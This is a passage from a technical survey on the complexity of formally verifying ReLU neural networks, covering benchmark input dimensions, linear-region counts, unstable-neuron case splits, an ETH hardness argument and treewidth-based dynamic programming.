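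There seem to be no published measurements of first-layer rank in trained networks, but there is little reason to expect the rank to be low by accident. Training starts from random weights, which almost always have the largest possible rank, and nothing in ordinary training forces exact linear dependence. A singular value decomposition may still show that the first-layer weight matrix W is close to a lower-rank matrix AB, so that W = AB + E with small entries in E. Dropping E changes the weighted sum of neuron i by at most the sum of |E_ij|·|x_j| over all inputs j, with each |x_j| at its largest allowed value. A verifier that allows for this error remains sound, but it may fail to decide some true properties.

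### Input dimensions of benchmark queries

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers on a shared set of queries every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an "effective input dimension" for each benchmark. For several benchmarks, the query descriptions imply a different number of varying inputs, shown in the last column.

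| Benchmark | What the network does | Listed dimension | Inputs that vary, if different |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | Randomly generated lattice networks | 2 | |
| Cersyve | Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | |
| LinearizeNN | Steers a taxiing aircraft from generated images | 4 | |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | |
| cGAN | Generates images of a vehicle ahead | 5 | |
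| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a quadrotor controller | 6 | |
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 30 | |
| ml4acopf | Predicts power flows in a grid | 22–402 | |
| Collins RUL CNN | Predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 2–16 in robustness queries |
| CORA (MNIST) | Classifies handwritten digits | 784 | |
| Dist Shift | Classifies digits after a learned distortion | 792 | 8, if the fixed image takes up 784 |
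| CORA (CIFAR-10) | Classifies small colour photographs | 3,072 | |
| MetaRoom | Recognises indoor objects | 5,376 | |
| TinyImageNet | Classifies larger photographs | 9,408 | 12,288 for the stated 64 × 64 colour images |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | From one pixel to the whole image |

The controllers have between two and six inputs, and the networks that take whole images have hundreds or thousands. The Collins and VGGNet16 rows show that the dimension also depends on the query. A network with 138 million parameters can have a low-dimensional query if only one pixel may change.

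In a deep network, the worst-case bound on the number of regions is too large to be useful even with five input dimensions. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, which gives a bound of about 2 × 10^38 regions. The safeNLP networks have only one hidden layer, of 128 neurons, but with 30 inputs the bound is still about 2 × 10^29.

A narrow first layer doesn't make the limit on regions manageable for the image classifiers either. The CORA networks have seven hidden layers of 250 neurons each, so the first layer's weight matrix has rank at most 250, even for CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs. At rank 250, the first layer alone can still produce up to 2^250 regions.

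### Why low-dimensional data rarely makes the query low-dimensional

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel values. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied dimension-estimation tools to common image datasets and found that their intrinsic dimension was far lower than the number of pixels. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways to change an image and stay within the dataset. They checked the tools on images from generative networks, where they could control the intrinsic dimension.

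The low dimension of the data does not help with the usual robustness query, which lets every pixel change by up to ε in either direction. The allowed inputs form a box with as many dimensions as the image has pixels. Almost every point in the box is a photograph with some noise added and lies off the surface that contains the data. The query has to include these points because an attacker could use them.

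Training on low-dimensional data also does not reliably lower the rank of the first layer. A step of plain gradient descent changes a neuron's first-layer weights by a linear combination of training images, so the component of the weights perpendicular to all the training images keeps its random initial value unless the training method also shrinks weights. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, its weights stay random, and the verifier must account for them when a query lets that pixel vary.

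Restricting the query to the data surface isn't enough to guarantee a low input dimension, because a curved surface of low dimension can still extend in every pixel direction. The MetaRoom queries, for example, concern an object seen by a camera that shifts or turns by a tiny amount, so the real images form a curve with one parameter. The benchmark replaces this curve with a box bounded by each pixel's smallest and largest values, which gives the query 5,376 dimensions.

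An explicit map from a few variables to images does help. A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, its latent variables, into an image. If the generator and the classifier are both ReLU networks, feeding the generator's output into the classifier gives a single ReLU network that can be verified as a whole. Its input dimension is the number m of generator inputs that vary. If the generator has ℓ₁ layers and the classifier ℓ₂, the combined network has ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − 2 hidden layers, because the generator's output layer merges with the classifier's first layer. The exponent in the enumeration bound becomes (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − 2)m. The added depth raises the exponent, but replacing thousands of pixels with a handful of variables lowers it far more.

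*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied this to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A conditional generative adversarial network, a generator trained against a second network that learns to detect generated images, learned to produce the camera image from the aircraft's state. The generator and controller together form a network with four inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe two of these as the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and the other two as latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The verification proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of initial states, for all images the generator can produce.

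The requirement is also easier to write down when the aircraft's state is an input. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that many safety properties concern the state rather than the pixels, and that no established mathematical model covers all the images a camera might record.

The proof does not cover real images that the generator cannot produce, such as one with an unusual shadow. The 2021 study compared two generators using a recall metric, but a good score on a sample does not extend the proof to all real images. The study left combining the generator with pixel noise for future work. Adding independent noise to every pixel would bring the input dimension back to that of the full image.

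### Counting regions in trained networks

Some networks come close to the worst case behind the enumeration bound. A construction by Telgarsky uses 3n + 4 neurons to compute a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth, each of which needs its own regions. But *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) found that most of the teeth disappeared after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to the weights and biases of such a network.

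They proved that a randomly initialised network has far fewer regions on average. Along a line segment of fixed length, the expected number grows in proportion to the total number of neurons, whatever the depth. Each region boundary on the segment is a point where some neuron's weighted sum crosses zero. With typical random weights the sum doesn't oscillate much, so each neuron adds only a few boundaries, even in the last layer.

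To test whether this still holds after training, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST to 95–98% accuracy. In each of six runs, they counted the regions along 100 lines, each passing through the origin and a random training image. At initialisation, the number of regions was close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training, then rose, and stayed within a small factor of its initial value over 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

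They also counted the regions of a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, within a square around three training images in the plane through them. They expected the count to be on the order of the number of neurons squared (192², or about 4 × 10^4), and it was. The counts were exact because they computed all the boundaries instead of testing sample points.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) extended the theory to all input dimensions d, bounding the average number of phase combinations at initialisation by the total number of neurons raised to the power d. In experiments the bound was tight both at initialisation and during training, even when the task was to memorise data. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives a more detailed bound, in which the expected number of regions for M neurons in total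 is of order (CM)^d/d! if M exceeds d, and of order 2^M otherwise, where C depends on the network's parameters.

This removes depth from the exponent, which greatly lowers the estimate for a deep network with few inputs. For the ACAS Xu networks, M = 300 and d = 5, so with C = 1 the estimate is about 2 × 10^10 regions instead of 2 × 10^38. Listing them all would still take about eight months at one millisecond each. The estimate is an average over random weights, so it guarantees nothing about a particular trained network. For an MNIST network with 192 neurons, M is smaller than d = 784, so the formula gives only the trivial limit of 2^192.

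In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained networks of width 64 and depth 5 on a two-dimensional toy dataset. A classifier had 9,232 regions near the data, though the true number may be somewhat higher because they found regions by recording the phases at points on a grid. Enumeration is clearly feasible here, since a verifier could check all 9,232 regions in about nine seconds at one millisecond per linear program. If depth 5 means five hidden layers, the worst-case limit is about 4 × 10^16 regions, whereas the formula for random weights gives about 51,000 with C = 1.

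They then trained encoders on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, for 100 epochs and counted regions in a plane through three data points. Supervised classifiers had 12,817 regions on MNIST and 78,178 on Fashion-MNIST. Encoders trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, had 4,297 and 8,080. Their accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points lower on both datasets.

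It is less clear how the number of regions changes during training. In their text, Muthivhi and van Zyl describe a rapid rise during the first ten epochs of supervised training and a slow decline from about the 20th. But in the caption of their graph, they describe a slight decrease followed by a rapid increase, which is closer to what Hanin and Rolnick saw in 2019.

Humayun and colleagues reported in 2024 that the number of linear regions near the training data drops sharply late in training, while the network becomes more robust to adversarial changes. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), Patel and Montúfar defined a local density of regions, averaged over the input distribution. They used it to study how such drops relate to robustness and to the low-dimensional representations that networks learn.

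*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) counted how often ReLUs change phase along line segments through data held out from training. A formula for random weights accurately predicted the counts at initialisation. After training, the counts depended strongly on whether a segment joined two images of the same class, joined images of different classes, or left the data surface. An average over random lines can therefore be a poor estimate of the number of regions around a particular image.

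### What lines and planes can show

Each linear region, defined by the phases of the neurons, is convex, so a line or plane meets it in at most one piece. An exact count on a slice therefore never counts a region twice and gives a lower bound on the number of regions in the full space. Sampling points on the slice also gives a lower bound but can miss small regions.

The number of regions on a slice, such as a line or plane, gives no useful upper bound on the number in the full input space. For a single hidden layer with 192 neurons and 784 inputs, whose hyperplanes are in general position, a line meets at most 193 regions and a plane at most 18,529, but the full space contains 2^192, or about 6 × 10^57. Estimating the full count from the count on a plane requires a model of how the regions are distributed, such as the formula for random weights. Slices are useful for comparing networks or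 following one network through training if they are chosen the same way each time, but they cannot show that a verifier will finish.

The set of inputs allowed in a robustness query is much smaller than the full input space, but it usually still contains region boundaries. In Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST experiments, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary was between about 0.4/M and 1.5/M for a network with M neurons. For 192 neurons, that is at most 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a box that lets each of the 784 pixels change by 1/255 has corners 0.11 from its centre, more than ten times that distance.

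Any neuron that changes phase along a line inside the allowed set is unstable, so counting the distinct neurons that change phase along a few such lines gives a lower bound on k. Neurons that never change phase on the sampled lines may still be unstable elsewhere in the box, and proving them stable requires bounds that hold for every allowed input.

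## Unstable neurons: counting the cases that remain

If the bounds used to prove neurons stable leave k neurons undecided, at most 2^k cases remain, and a verifier can answer the query by solving one linear program for each.

### One linear program for each combination of phases

To check a requirement v·y ≤ u on the output y, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. Go through the layers in order and compute a lower bound L and an upper bound U on each neuron's weighted sum over the allowed inputs.
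2. If L ≥ 0, replace the ReLU with the identity, because the neuron always passes its sum through. If U ≤ 0, replace its output with 0. If L < 0 < U, count the neuron as unstable.
3. For each of the 2^k ways to assign phases to the unstable neurons, write the network as an affine function. Maximise v·y over the allowed inputs for which every unstable neuron's weighted sum has the sign that its phase requires.
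4. If some maximum exceeds u, return the input that attains it as a counterexample. Otherwise the requirement holds.

Every allowed input belongs to at least one combination of phases, so the algorithm cannot miss a counterexample. Each linear program has d variables and k inequalities, plus those that describe the allowed inputs. The total time is 2^k·poly(N), so verification is FPT in k. The input dimension d and the number of layers ℓ appear in the exponent of the enumeration bound, but here they affect only the polynomial factor.

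At one millisecond per linear program, k = 20 takes about 17 minutes, k = 30 about 12 days and k = 40 about 35 years. A thousand machines would raise the largest feasible k by only about ten.

Many verifiers pass the same case distinction to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are linear programs where some variables are binary (0 or 1). An unstable neuron with weighted sum z and output h gets a binary variable a and the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U·a and h ≤ z − L·(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. Stable neurons don't need a binary variable, so the MILP has k binary variables.

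### A network with five hidden neurons

Let x₁ and x₂ both range from −1 to 1. The first hidden layer computes

a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), a₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 3), a₃ = max(0, x₂ − 2),

the second computes

b₁ = max(0, a₂ − a₁), b₂ = max(0, a₁ + a₃ − 1),

and the output is y = b₁ + b₂. The requirement is y ≤ 5.5.

Interval bounds treat each neuron separately, using only the lowest and highest values of the neurons before it. The weighted sum of a₁ lies between −2 and 2, that of a₂ between 1 and 5, and that of a₃ between −3 and −1. So a₂ is always active, a₃ is always inactive and a₁ is unstable. In the second layer, a₂ − a₁ lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 5 − 0 = 5, and a₁ + a₃ − 1 lies between −1 and 1. Both neurons look unstable, so k = 3, counting a₁. The upper bound on the output is 5 + 1 = 6, which is too high to prove the requirement.

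The lower bound of −1 for b₁ assumes that a₂ is at its lowest while a₁ is at its highest, which never happens. A linear bound can take the connection into account. For weighted sums between −2 and 2, the graph of the ReLU lies below the straight line that joins its two ends, so a₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. Therefore

a₂ − a₁ ≥ (x₁ − x₂ + 3) − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 = x₁/2 − 3x₂/2 + 2,

which is at least 0 for all allowed inputs. So b₁ is always active, and k falls to 2.

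Replacing the stable neurons leaves

a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), b₂ = max(0, a₁ − 1), y = x₁ − x₂ + 3 − a₁ + b₂.

| a₁ | b₂ | Where | Output y | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − x₂ + 3 | 5 |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 3 − 2x₂ | 5 |
| active | active | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ − x₂ + 2 | 3 |
| inactive | active | nowhere | | |

No maximum exceeds 5.5, so the requirement holds. The last combination is impossible, because b₂'s weighted sum is −1 whenever a₁ is 0. A verifier that fixes a₁ first can detect this and skip the case. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a method that looks for neurons like b₂, which become stable once the verifier has fixed the phases of others.

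### What remains after the stable neurons are gone

The same substitution works for any network. Number the unstable neurons h₁, …, h_k in the order of their layers. After substitution, the weighted sum of each one is an affine function of the inputs and of the unstable neurons in earlier layers. The outputs are affine functions of the inputs and of all k unstable neurons. With m outputs, writing this down takes at most

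k(d + 1) + k(k − 1)/2 + m(d + k + 1)

numbers. For a digit classifier with d = 784, m = 10 and k = 20, that is 23,940, whether the original network had a thousand neurons or a million. Only the length of the numbers still depends on the original network, because each is a sum of products of weights along paths through the layers.

Ordinary verifiers expect a network in layers, but the folded network has direct connections from the inputs to later neurons. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, restore the layers by adding a few always-active neurons that carry these connections. In their example, a network has two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of five neurons. Four of the neurons are stable, and the outputs become

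y₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 − h and y₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 + h,

where h is the unstable neuron. Two new neurons carry the affine parts. Since x₁ − x₂ + 1 can be negative, they add 1 to its bias to keep that neuron active and subtract 1 again in the output layer. In general, a hidden layer needs no more of these merged neurons than the next layer has neurons. The reduction therefore starts at the last hidden layer, where the next layer is the short list of outputs, and works backwards.

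The reduced network has the same outputs as the original on every allowed input, so a proof or counterexample for one is valid for the other. Other reductions do not preserve this equivalence. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) merges neurons whose outputs stay close to a common value and adds an interval for the error to the next layer. A proof for the resulting network still covers the original, but a failed proof is inconclusive because the added error may have caused the failure.

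### Why k depends on the bounding method

Deciding exactly whether a neuron is stable is as hard as verification. Zhong and colleagues show this by adding a ReLU after a network's output. Checking whether that ReLU is always active means checking whether the output is ever negative, which is a verification query.

In theory, one could still use the exact number of unstable neurons, k*, as the parameter. A verifier can work layer by layer. At most k* neurons in earlier layers are unstable, so it can classify each neuron in the current layer by minimising and maximising its weighted sum over the at most 2^k* combinations of their phases. This takes at most 2^(k*+1) linear programs per neuron, so verification is also FPT in k*. But measuring k* this way can take longer than answering the query, so it doesn't provide a quick advance estimate of the work. In practice, verifiers therefore use a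 fast bounding method, and looser bounds make k larger.

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) measured how much looser bounds increase the count of unstable neurons. The networks have two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons, and classify MNIST digits when each pixel can change by up to 0.1. The paper compared plain interval bounds with an improved version that writes the outputs of always-active neurons in terms of earlier values. Suppose an input t ranges from 0 to 1 and two neurons compute t + 2 and −t + 2. Plain intervals put their sum between 3 and 5. Both neurons are always active, so in the improved version t cancels and the sum is exactly 4.

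The table gives the average number of unstable neurons in the third layer.

| Network | Verifier's own count | Improved intervals | Plain intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.73 | 43.40 (+36.8%) | 69.96 (+120.5%) |
| Trained for stability | 14.67 | 18.97 (+29.4%) | 33.51 (+128.5%) |

Xiao and colleagues contrast an overestimate of 128.5% for plain intervals with 36.8% for the improved version, but the two figures come from different networks. On either network alone, plain intervals overestimate by roughly four times as much as the improved version. The verifier's count, which they label "exact", may also be slightly too high because they ran the verifier with its default bounds. Those bounds come from linear programs that replace each ReLU with looser linear constraints.

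In the first layer, all three counts agree because interval bounds are exact when each input varies independently. In the second layer of the control network, plain intervals overestimate by only 1.7%. Errors build up with depth because each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's bounds. Over the whole control network, plain intervals leave about 320 neurons undecided, while the verifier leaves about 278. The 41 extra neurons would multiply the number of combinations by about 2 × 10^12.

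Linear bound propagation, which applies the straight-line argument from the example to every neuron in every layer, is now the usual choice. Zhong and colleagues ran two versions of it on twelve benchmark networks: CROWN, which uses fixed lines, and α-CROWN, which adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds. CROWN's average time per query, including the removal of stable neurons, ranged from 0.14 to 3.5 seconds across the networks. On a fully connected network with 1,536 neurons, CROWN left 992 unstable neurons in 0.14 seconds, and α-CROWN left 901 in 3.1 seconds. On most of the other networks, the two counts differed by less than 3%.

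These times are short for a single measurement, but they add up if the verifier has to recompute the bounds after every split. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that for a network with 6,244 hidden neurons, a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while reusing the stored linear bounds on a smaller box of inputs takes 0.3 seconds.

### Why the exponential in k cannot be removed

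The factor 2^k comes from trying every combination of active and inactive states for the k unstable neurons. Under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), no method can avoid running time exponential in k in the worst case. The argument uses a network from Soltanalian (2026). *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* uses that network to prove a theorem about noise in the weights.

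The network encodes a 3-SAT formula with m clauses (m no longer counts outputs) and has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. A clause has three literals, which are variables or their negations. If a variable's input is x, the literal has the value x, or 1 − x if it is negated. For a clause with literal values p, q and r, four ReLUs compute

(2/3)·[max(0, p − ½) + max(0, q − ½) + max(0, r − ½)] − max(0, (p + q + r)/3 − ⅓).

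The output is the sum of these expressions over all clauses. The first three ReLUs increase the sum when literals are true, and the fourth subtracts the excess when more than one is true.

| Literal values | First three ReLUs | Fourth ReLU | Clause total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

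If every input is 0 or 1, the output is therefore a third of the number of satisfied clauses. Soltanalian proves that inputs in between cannot do better, so the maximum over the whole box is

(m − u*)/3,

where u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

To see why, let δ be the distance from a literal's value to the nearer of 0 and 1. Then (2/3)·max(0, p − ½) = (p − δ)/3. If p ≥ ½, then δ = 1 − p and both sides equal (2p − 1)/3. If p < ½, then δ = p and both sides are 0. Let s = p + q + r, and let D be the sum of the three distances. The clause total becomes

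(s − D)/3 − max(0, s/3 − ⅓) = (min(s, 1) − D)/3.

Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with ½ going to 1, never lowers any clause's total. If a clause is true after rounding, its total becomes 1/3, and it cannot have been higher before. If a clause is false after rounding, each of its literals was at most ½ before and so equal to its own distance. Then s = D, so the total was at most 0, and rounding makes it exactly 0. Some assignment of zeros and ones therefore attains the maximum.

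For example, one formula consists of the eight clauses that contain A, B and C, each either negated or not. Every assignment violates exactly one of them, so the maximum of the 32-neuron network is 7/3. Soltanalian also computed the maximum with a MILP solver for 18 random formulas with up to 47 clauses, and the results matched the identity to within rounding error.

The network's maximum output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. The query "is the output always at most (m − 1)/3?" therefore has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network has only 4m ReLUs, so k is at most 4m for every bounding method.

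Soltanalian's theorem does not itself give a lower bound on running time, but combining it with ETH does. A verifier that ran in 2^o(k)·poly(N) time would solve 3-SAT with m clauses in 2^o(m) time. This does not yet contradict ETH, because ETH concerns the number of variables v, and a formula can have on the order of v³ clauses. The sparsification lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane (2001) provides the missing step. For any ε > 0, it turns a formula with v variables into at most 2^(εv) formulas with at most c·v clauses each, where c depends only on ε. The original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the new formulas is, and the conversion takes 2^(εv)·poly(v) time.

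Running the verifier on all the new formulas would take 2^(εv)·2^o(v) time. If ε shrank slowly as v grew, this would solve 3-SAT in 2^o(v) time, which ETH rules out. Sälzer and Lange's one-layer network would also work, since its neuron count, 2v + m, is likewise proportional to v after sparsification.

Even approximating a network's maximum can be NP-hard. Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those where no assignment satisfies more than nine tenths of the clauses. By Soltanalian's identity, it is also NP-hard to distinguish a network whose maximum is m/3 from one whose maximum is at most nine tenths of that.

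ETH still allows a smaller base than 2. For k = 40, a verifier that solved 1.5^k linear programs instead of 2^k would finish in about three hours instead of 35 years. The networks in the proof also have as many inputs as the formula has variables. With few inputs, enumerating the regions can be much faster. If a single hidden layer has 40 unstable neurons and the network has d = 5 inputs, at most 760,099 of the roughly 10^12 combinations of phases occur.

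### Neurons that are stable for every possible input

For a fixed network, enlarging the set of allowed inputs can turn stable neurons into unstable ones but never the reverse. A neuron that is stable on the largest possible set, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, is therefore stable in every query and can be removed permanently. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, searched for such neurons in fully connected classifiers with two to five hidden layers.

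Their algorithm uses the fact that two inputs are enough to prove a neuron unstable, one that activates it and one that doesn't. It first runs the training set through the network and records which phases each neuron enters. A MILP then searches for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a phase not yet seen for them. When the solver proves that no input puts any neuron into a new phase, all the neurons seen in only one phase are stable. On CIFAR-10 networks, this was a median of 183 times faster than an earlier method that solved separate problems for each neuron.

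Without regularization, Serra and colleagues could remove almost nothing. When they added an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero during training, they could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from large enough MNIST networks with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they removed up to 56% of the connections. The share of connections is larger because removing a neuron also removes every connection into and out of it. Removing 20% of the neurons from each of two adjacent layers removes 36% of the connections between them, and removing about a third of the neurons removes 56%.

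These savings are useful for compression, but they hardly make it more feasible to check 2^k cases. If a network with two hidden layers of 400 neurons each loses a fifth of those neurons, 640 remain, and 2^640 is about 5 × 10^192.

Many more neurons appear stable when only the training images are considered. Depending on the dataset, 32% to 42% of the neurons never changed phase on the training images, and only about 1% of those neurons changed phase on the test images. So a large share of a network's neurons may be stable on realistic images while almost none are stable on every possible array of pixel values. The small box in a robustness query lies between these two cases.

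### Counts around individual images

Zhong and colleagues removed the stable neurons from twelve image classifiers used in competition and academic benchmarks, using about 30 robustness queries for each network. They excluded queries with known counterexamples, and either took the perturbation radii from the benchmark files or set their own. They list seven of the networks as trained without defence against adversarial changes. In the network names, M stands for MNIST and C for CIFAR-10.

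| Network | Type | ReLUs | Left after CROWN (average) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M_256x6 | fully connected | 1,536 | 992 | 65% |
| M_ConvMed | convolutional | 5,704 | 2,211 | 39% |
| C_8_255Simp | convolutional | 16,634 | 2,168 | 13% |
| C_WideKW | convolutional | 6,244 | 567 | 9% |
| C_Resnet4b | residual | 14,436 | 7,607 | 53% |
| C_ResnetA | residual | 11,364 | 4,655 | 41% |
| C_ResnetB | residual | 11,364 | 4,426 | 39% |

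The "KW" in C_WideKW may refer to Kolter and Wong, who developed a training method for provable robustness, so this network's low count may not be typical of ordinary training. In the five networks with a listed defence, between 2.5% and 10% of the neurons remained unstable.

These counts are upper limits on k because they include the merged neurons that keep the network in layers. They also imply a lower limit. Each reduced hidden layer contains its own unstable neurons and at most as many merged neurons as the next layer has in total, so a reduced network with h hidden layers and ten outputs has at most h·(k + 10) neurons. For M_256x6, which has six hidden layers, k must therefore average at least 155. The lower limits for the three convolutional networks in the table are 727, 713 and 179. Even 155 unstable neurons give about 5 × 10^46 combinations.

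Zhou and colleagues give a range of 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, or 13% to 26%, for a network of 6,244 neurons in layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100. C_WideKW also has 6,244 neurons in three layers. If it is the same network, the two papers' figures differ because k depends on the queries and the bounds.

Which neurons are unstable also changes from query to query. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied this in networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, with the aim of reusing one proof for many queries on the same image. Such a proof has to treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any of the queries. If the queries have different unstable neurons, the combined set soon becomes too large for the proof to succeed. The potential for reuse varied widely between networks and training methods.

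Xiao and colleagues counted unstable neurons in an MNIST network trained with adversarial training alone, which uses perturbed images but includes no step to make neurons stable. At a radius of 0.1, an average of 1,518 were unstable over the first 100 test images. If each convolution halves the height and width of the image, the network has 4,804 ReLUs, so about 32% were unstable. Adding an L1 penalty and pruning reduced the count to 278.

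The number of combinations depends on how many neurons are unstable, not on their share of the network. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 100 unstable neurons out of 1,000 to be much easier to verify than one with 200 neurons, all unstable. The largest network that Zhong and colleagues tested had the smallest share of unstable neurons left, 2.5%, but that was still 7,207 out of 286,820. The share, which *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) calls the unstable neuron ratio, is useful for comparing training methods on one architecture.

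Zhong and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the neural network verification competition in 2021 and 2022, ran 1.5 times faster on average after they removed stable neurons from the networks. The speedup was 2.5 times on the largest network, which shrank by a factor of about 40, but only 1.1 times on M_256x6, which kept most of its neurons.

These ordinary networks all have far more than the 30 or so unstable neurons for which trying all 2^k combinations is feasible. The adversarially trained MNIST network has 2^1518 combinations, or about 10^457. However, the MILP verifier that Xiao and colleagues used proved robustness for 19 of the 100 images within an hour each, so it must have settled most of the combinations without trying them one by one.

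## Treewidth: when a network can be solved piece by piece

Trying all 2^k combinations of phases ignores which neurons affect one another. Suppose a network consists of two halves with separate inputs and 20 unstable neurons each, and the output neuron adds their results. The largest output is then the sum of the two halves' largest outputs. A verifier can find it by solving 2 · 2^20 (about two million) linear programs instead of 2^40 (about 10^12). Treewidth extends this idea to networks whose parts overlap slightly.

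### A tree decomposition of six neurons

Consider a network with five inputs, two hidden layers and one output.

| Neuron | Direct inputs |
|---|---|
| a₁ | x₁, x₂ |
| a₂ | x₃ |
| a₃ | x₄, x₅ |
| b₁ | a₁, a₂ |
| b₂ | a₂, a₃ |
| y | b₁, b₂ |

In the interaction graph, each neuron and its direct inputs all have edges to one another. If an inequality in the query involves several inputs or several outputs, these also need edges to one another.

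A tree decomposition puts the vertices of a graph into overlapping sets, called bags, and connects the bags to form a tree. It has to meet three conditions:

1. Every vertex is in at least one bag.
2. The two ends of every edge are together in at least one bag.
3. The bags that contain any given vertex form a connected part of the tree.

For the example, five of the bags form a chain:

{x₁, x₂, a₁} – {a₁, a₂, b₁} – {a₂, b₁, b₂} – {a₂, a₃, b₂} – {x₄, x₅, a₃}

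The other two bags, {x₃, a₂} and {b₁, b₂, y}, are each joined to the middle bag. The neuron a₂ is in four bags, and these are connected, as condition 3 requires.

The width of a tree decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, which is 2 here. The treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its tree decompositions. Vertices that all have edges to one another always share a bag, so a triangle forces a treewidth of at least 2, and the example has treewidth exactly 2. For the same reason, every neuron shares a bag with all its direct inputs, so a verifier can check each neuron's computation within one bag.

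Finding the treewidth of a graph is NP-hard. But the algorithm below works with any tree decomposition, and the width of any decomposition is an upper bound on the treewidth.

### Dynamic programming with finitely many values

Suppose that all inputs and neurons in the example take only the values 0 and 1, and that each neuron outputs 1 when its weighted sum reaches a threshold:

a₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, a₂ = 1 if x₃ ≥ 1, a₃ = 1 if x₄ + x₅ ≥ 1,

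b₁ = 1 if a₁ − a₂ ≥ 1, b₂ = 1 if a₂ + a₃ ≥ 2, y = 1 if b₁ + b₂ ≥ 2.

The property to verify is that y is always 0. Bounding each neuron separately doesn't prove it, because b₁ and b₂ can each be 1. Dynamic programming, which builds the solution of a problem from stored solutions of its parts, works from the ends of the tree towards the output:

1. On the left, a₁ can be 0 or 1. The possible values of (a₁, a₂, b₁) are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The remaining bags don't contain a₁, so the algorithm drops it and keeps the pairs (a₂, b₁) = (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0).
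2. On the right, the same procedure leaves the pairs (a₂, b₂) = (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1).
3. In the middle bag, the algorithm combines pairs that agree on a₂. This gives (a₂, b₁, b₂) = (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1).
4. In none of these are b₁ and b₂ both 1, so y is always 0.

The algorithm can safely drop a neuron that is missing from the next bag, because condition 3 prevents it from reappearing in a later one. To find the largest output instead, the algorithm stores the best value so far with each entry.

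If every neuron takes one of q values, the table for a bag has at most q^(treewidth+1) entries. The decomposition needs no more bags than the graph has vertices, so the total time is q^(treewidth+1)·poly(N). The example has only 32 possible input combinations, so running the network on all of them would be just as easy. A network with 100 binary inputs and the same treewidth of 2 would have about 10^30 combinations, but each table would still have at most eight entries.

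| Values per neuron | Treewidth 2 | Treewidth 7 | Treewidth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 256 | 2.1 million |
| 16 (4 bits) | 4,096 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 256 (8 bits) | 17 million | 1.8 × 10^19 | 3.7 × 10^50 |

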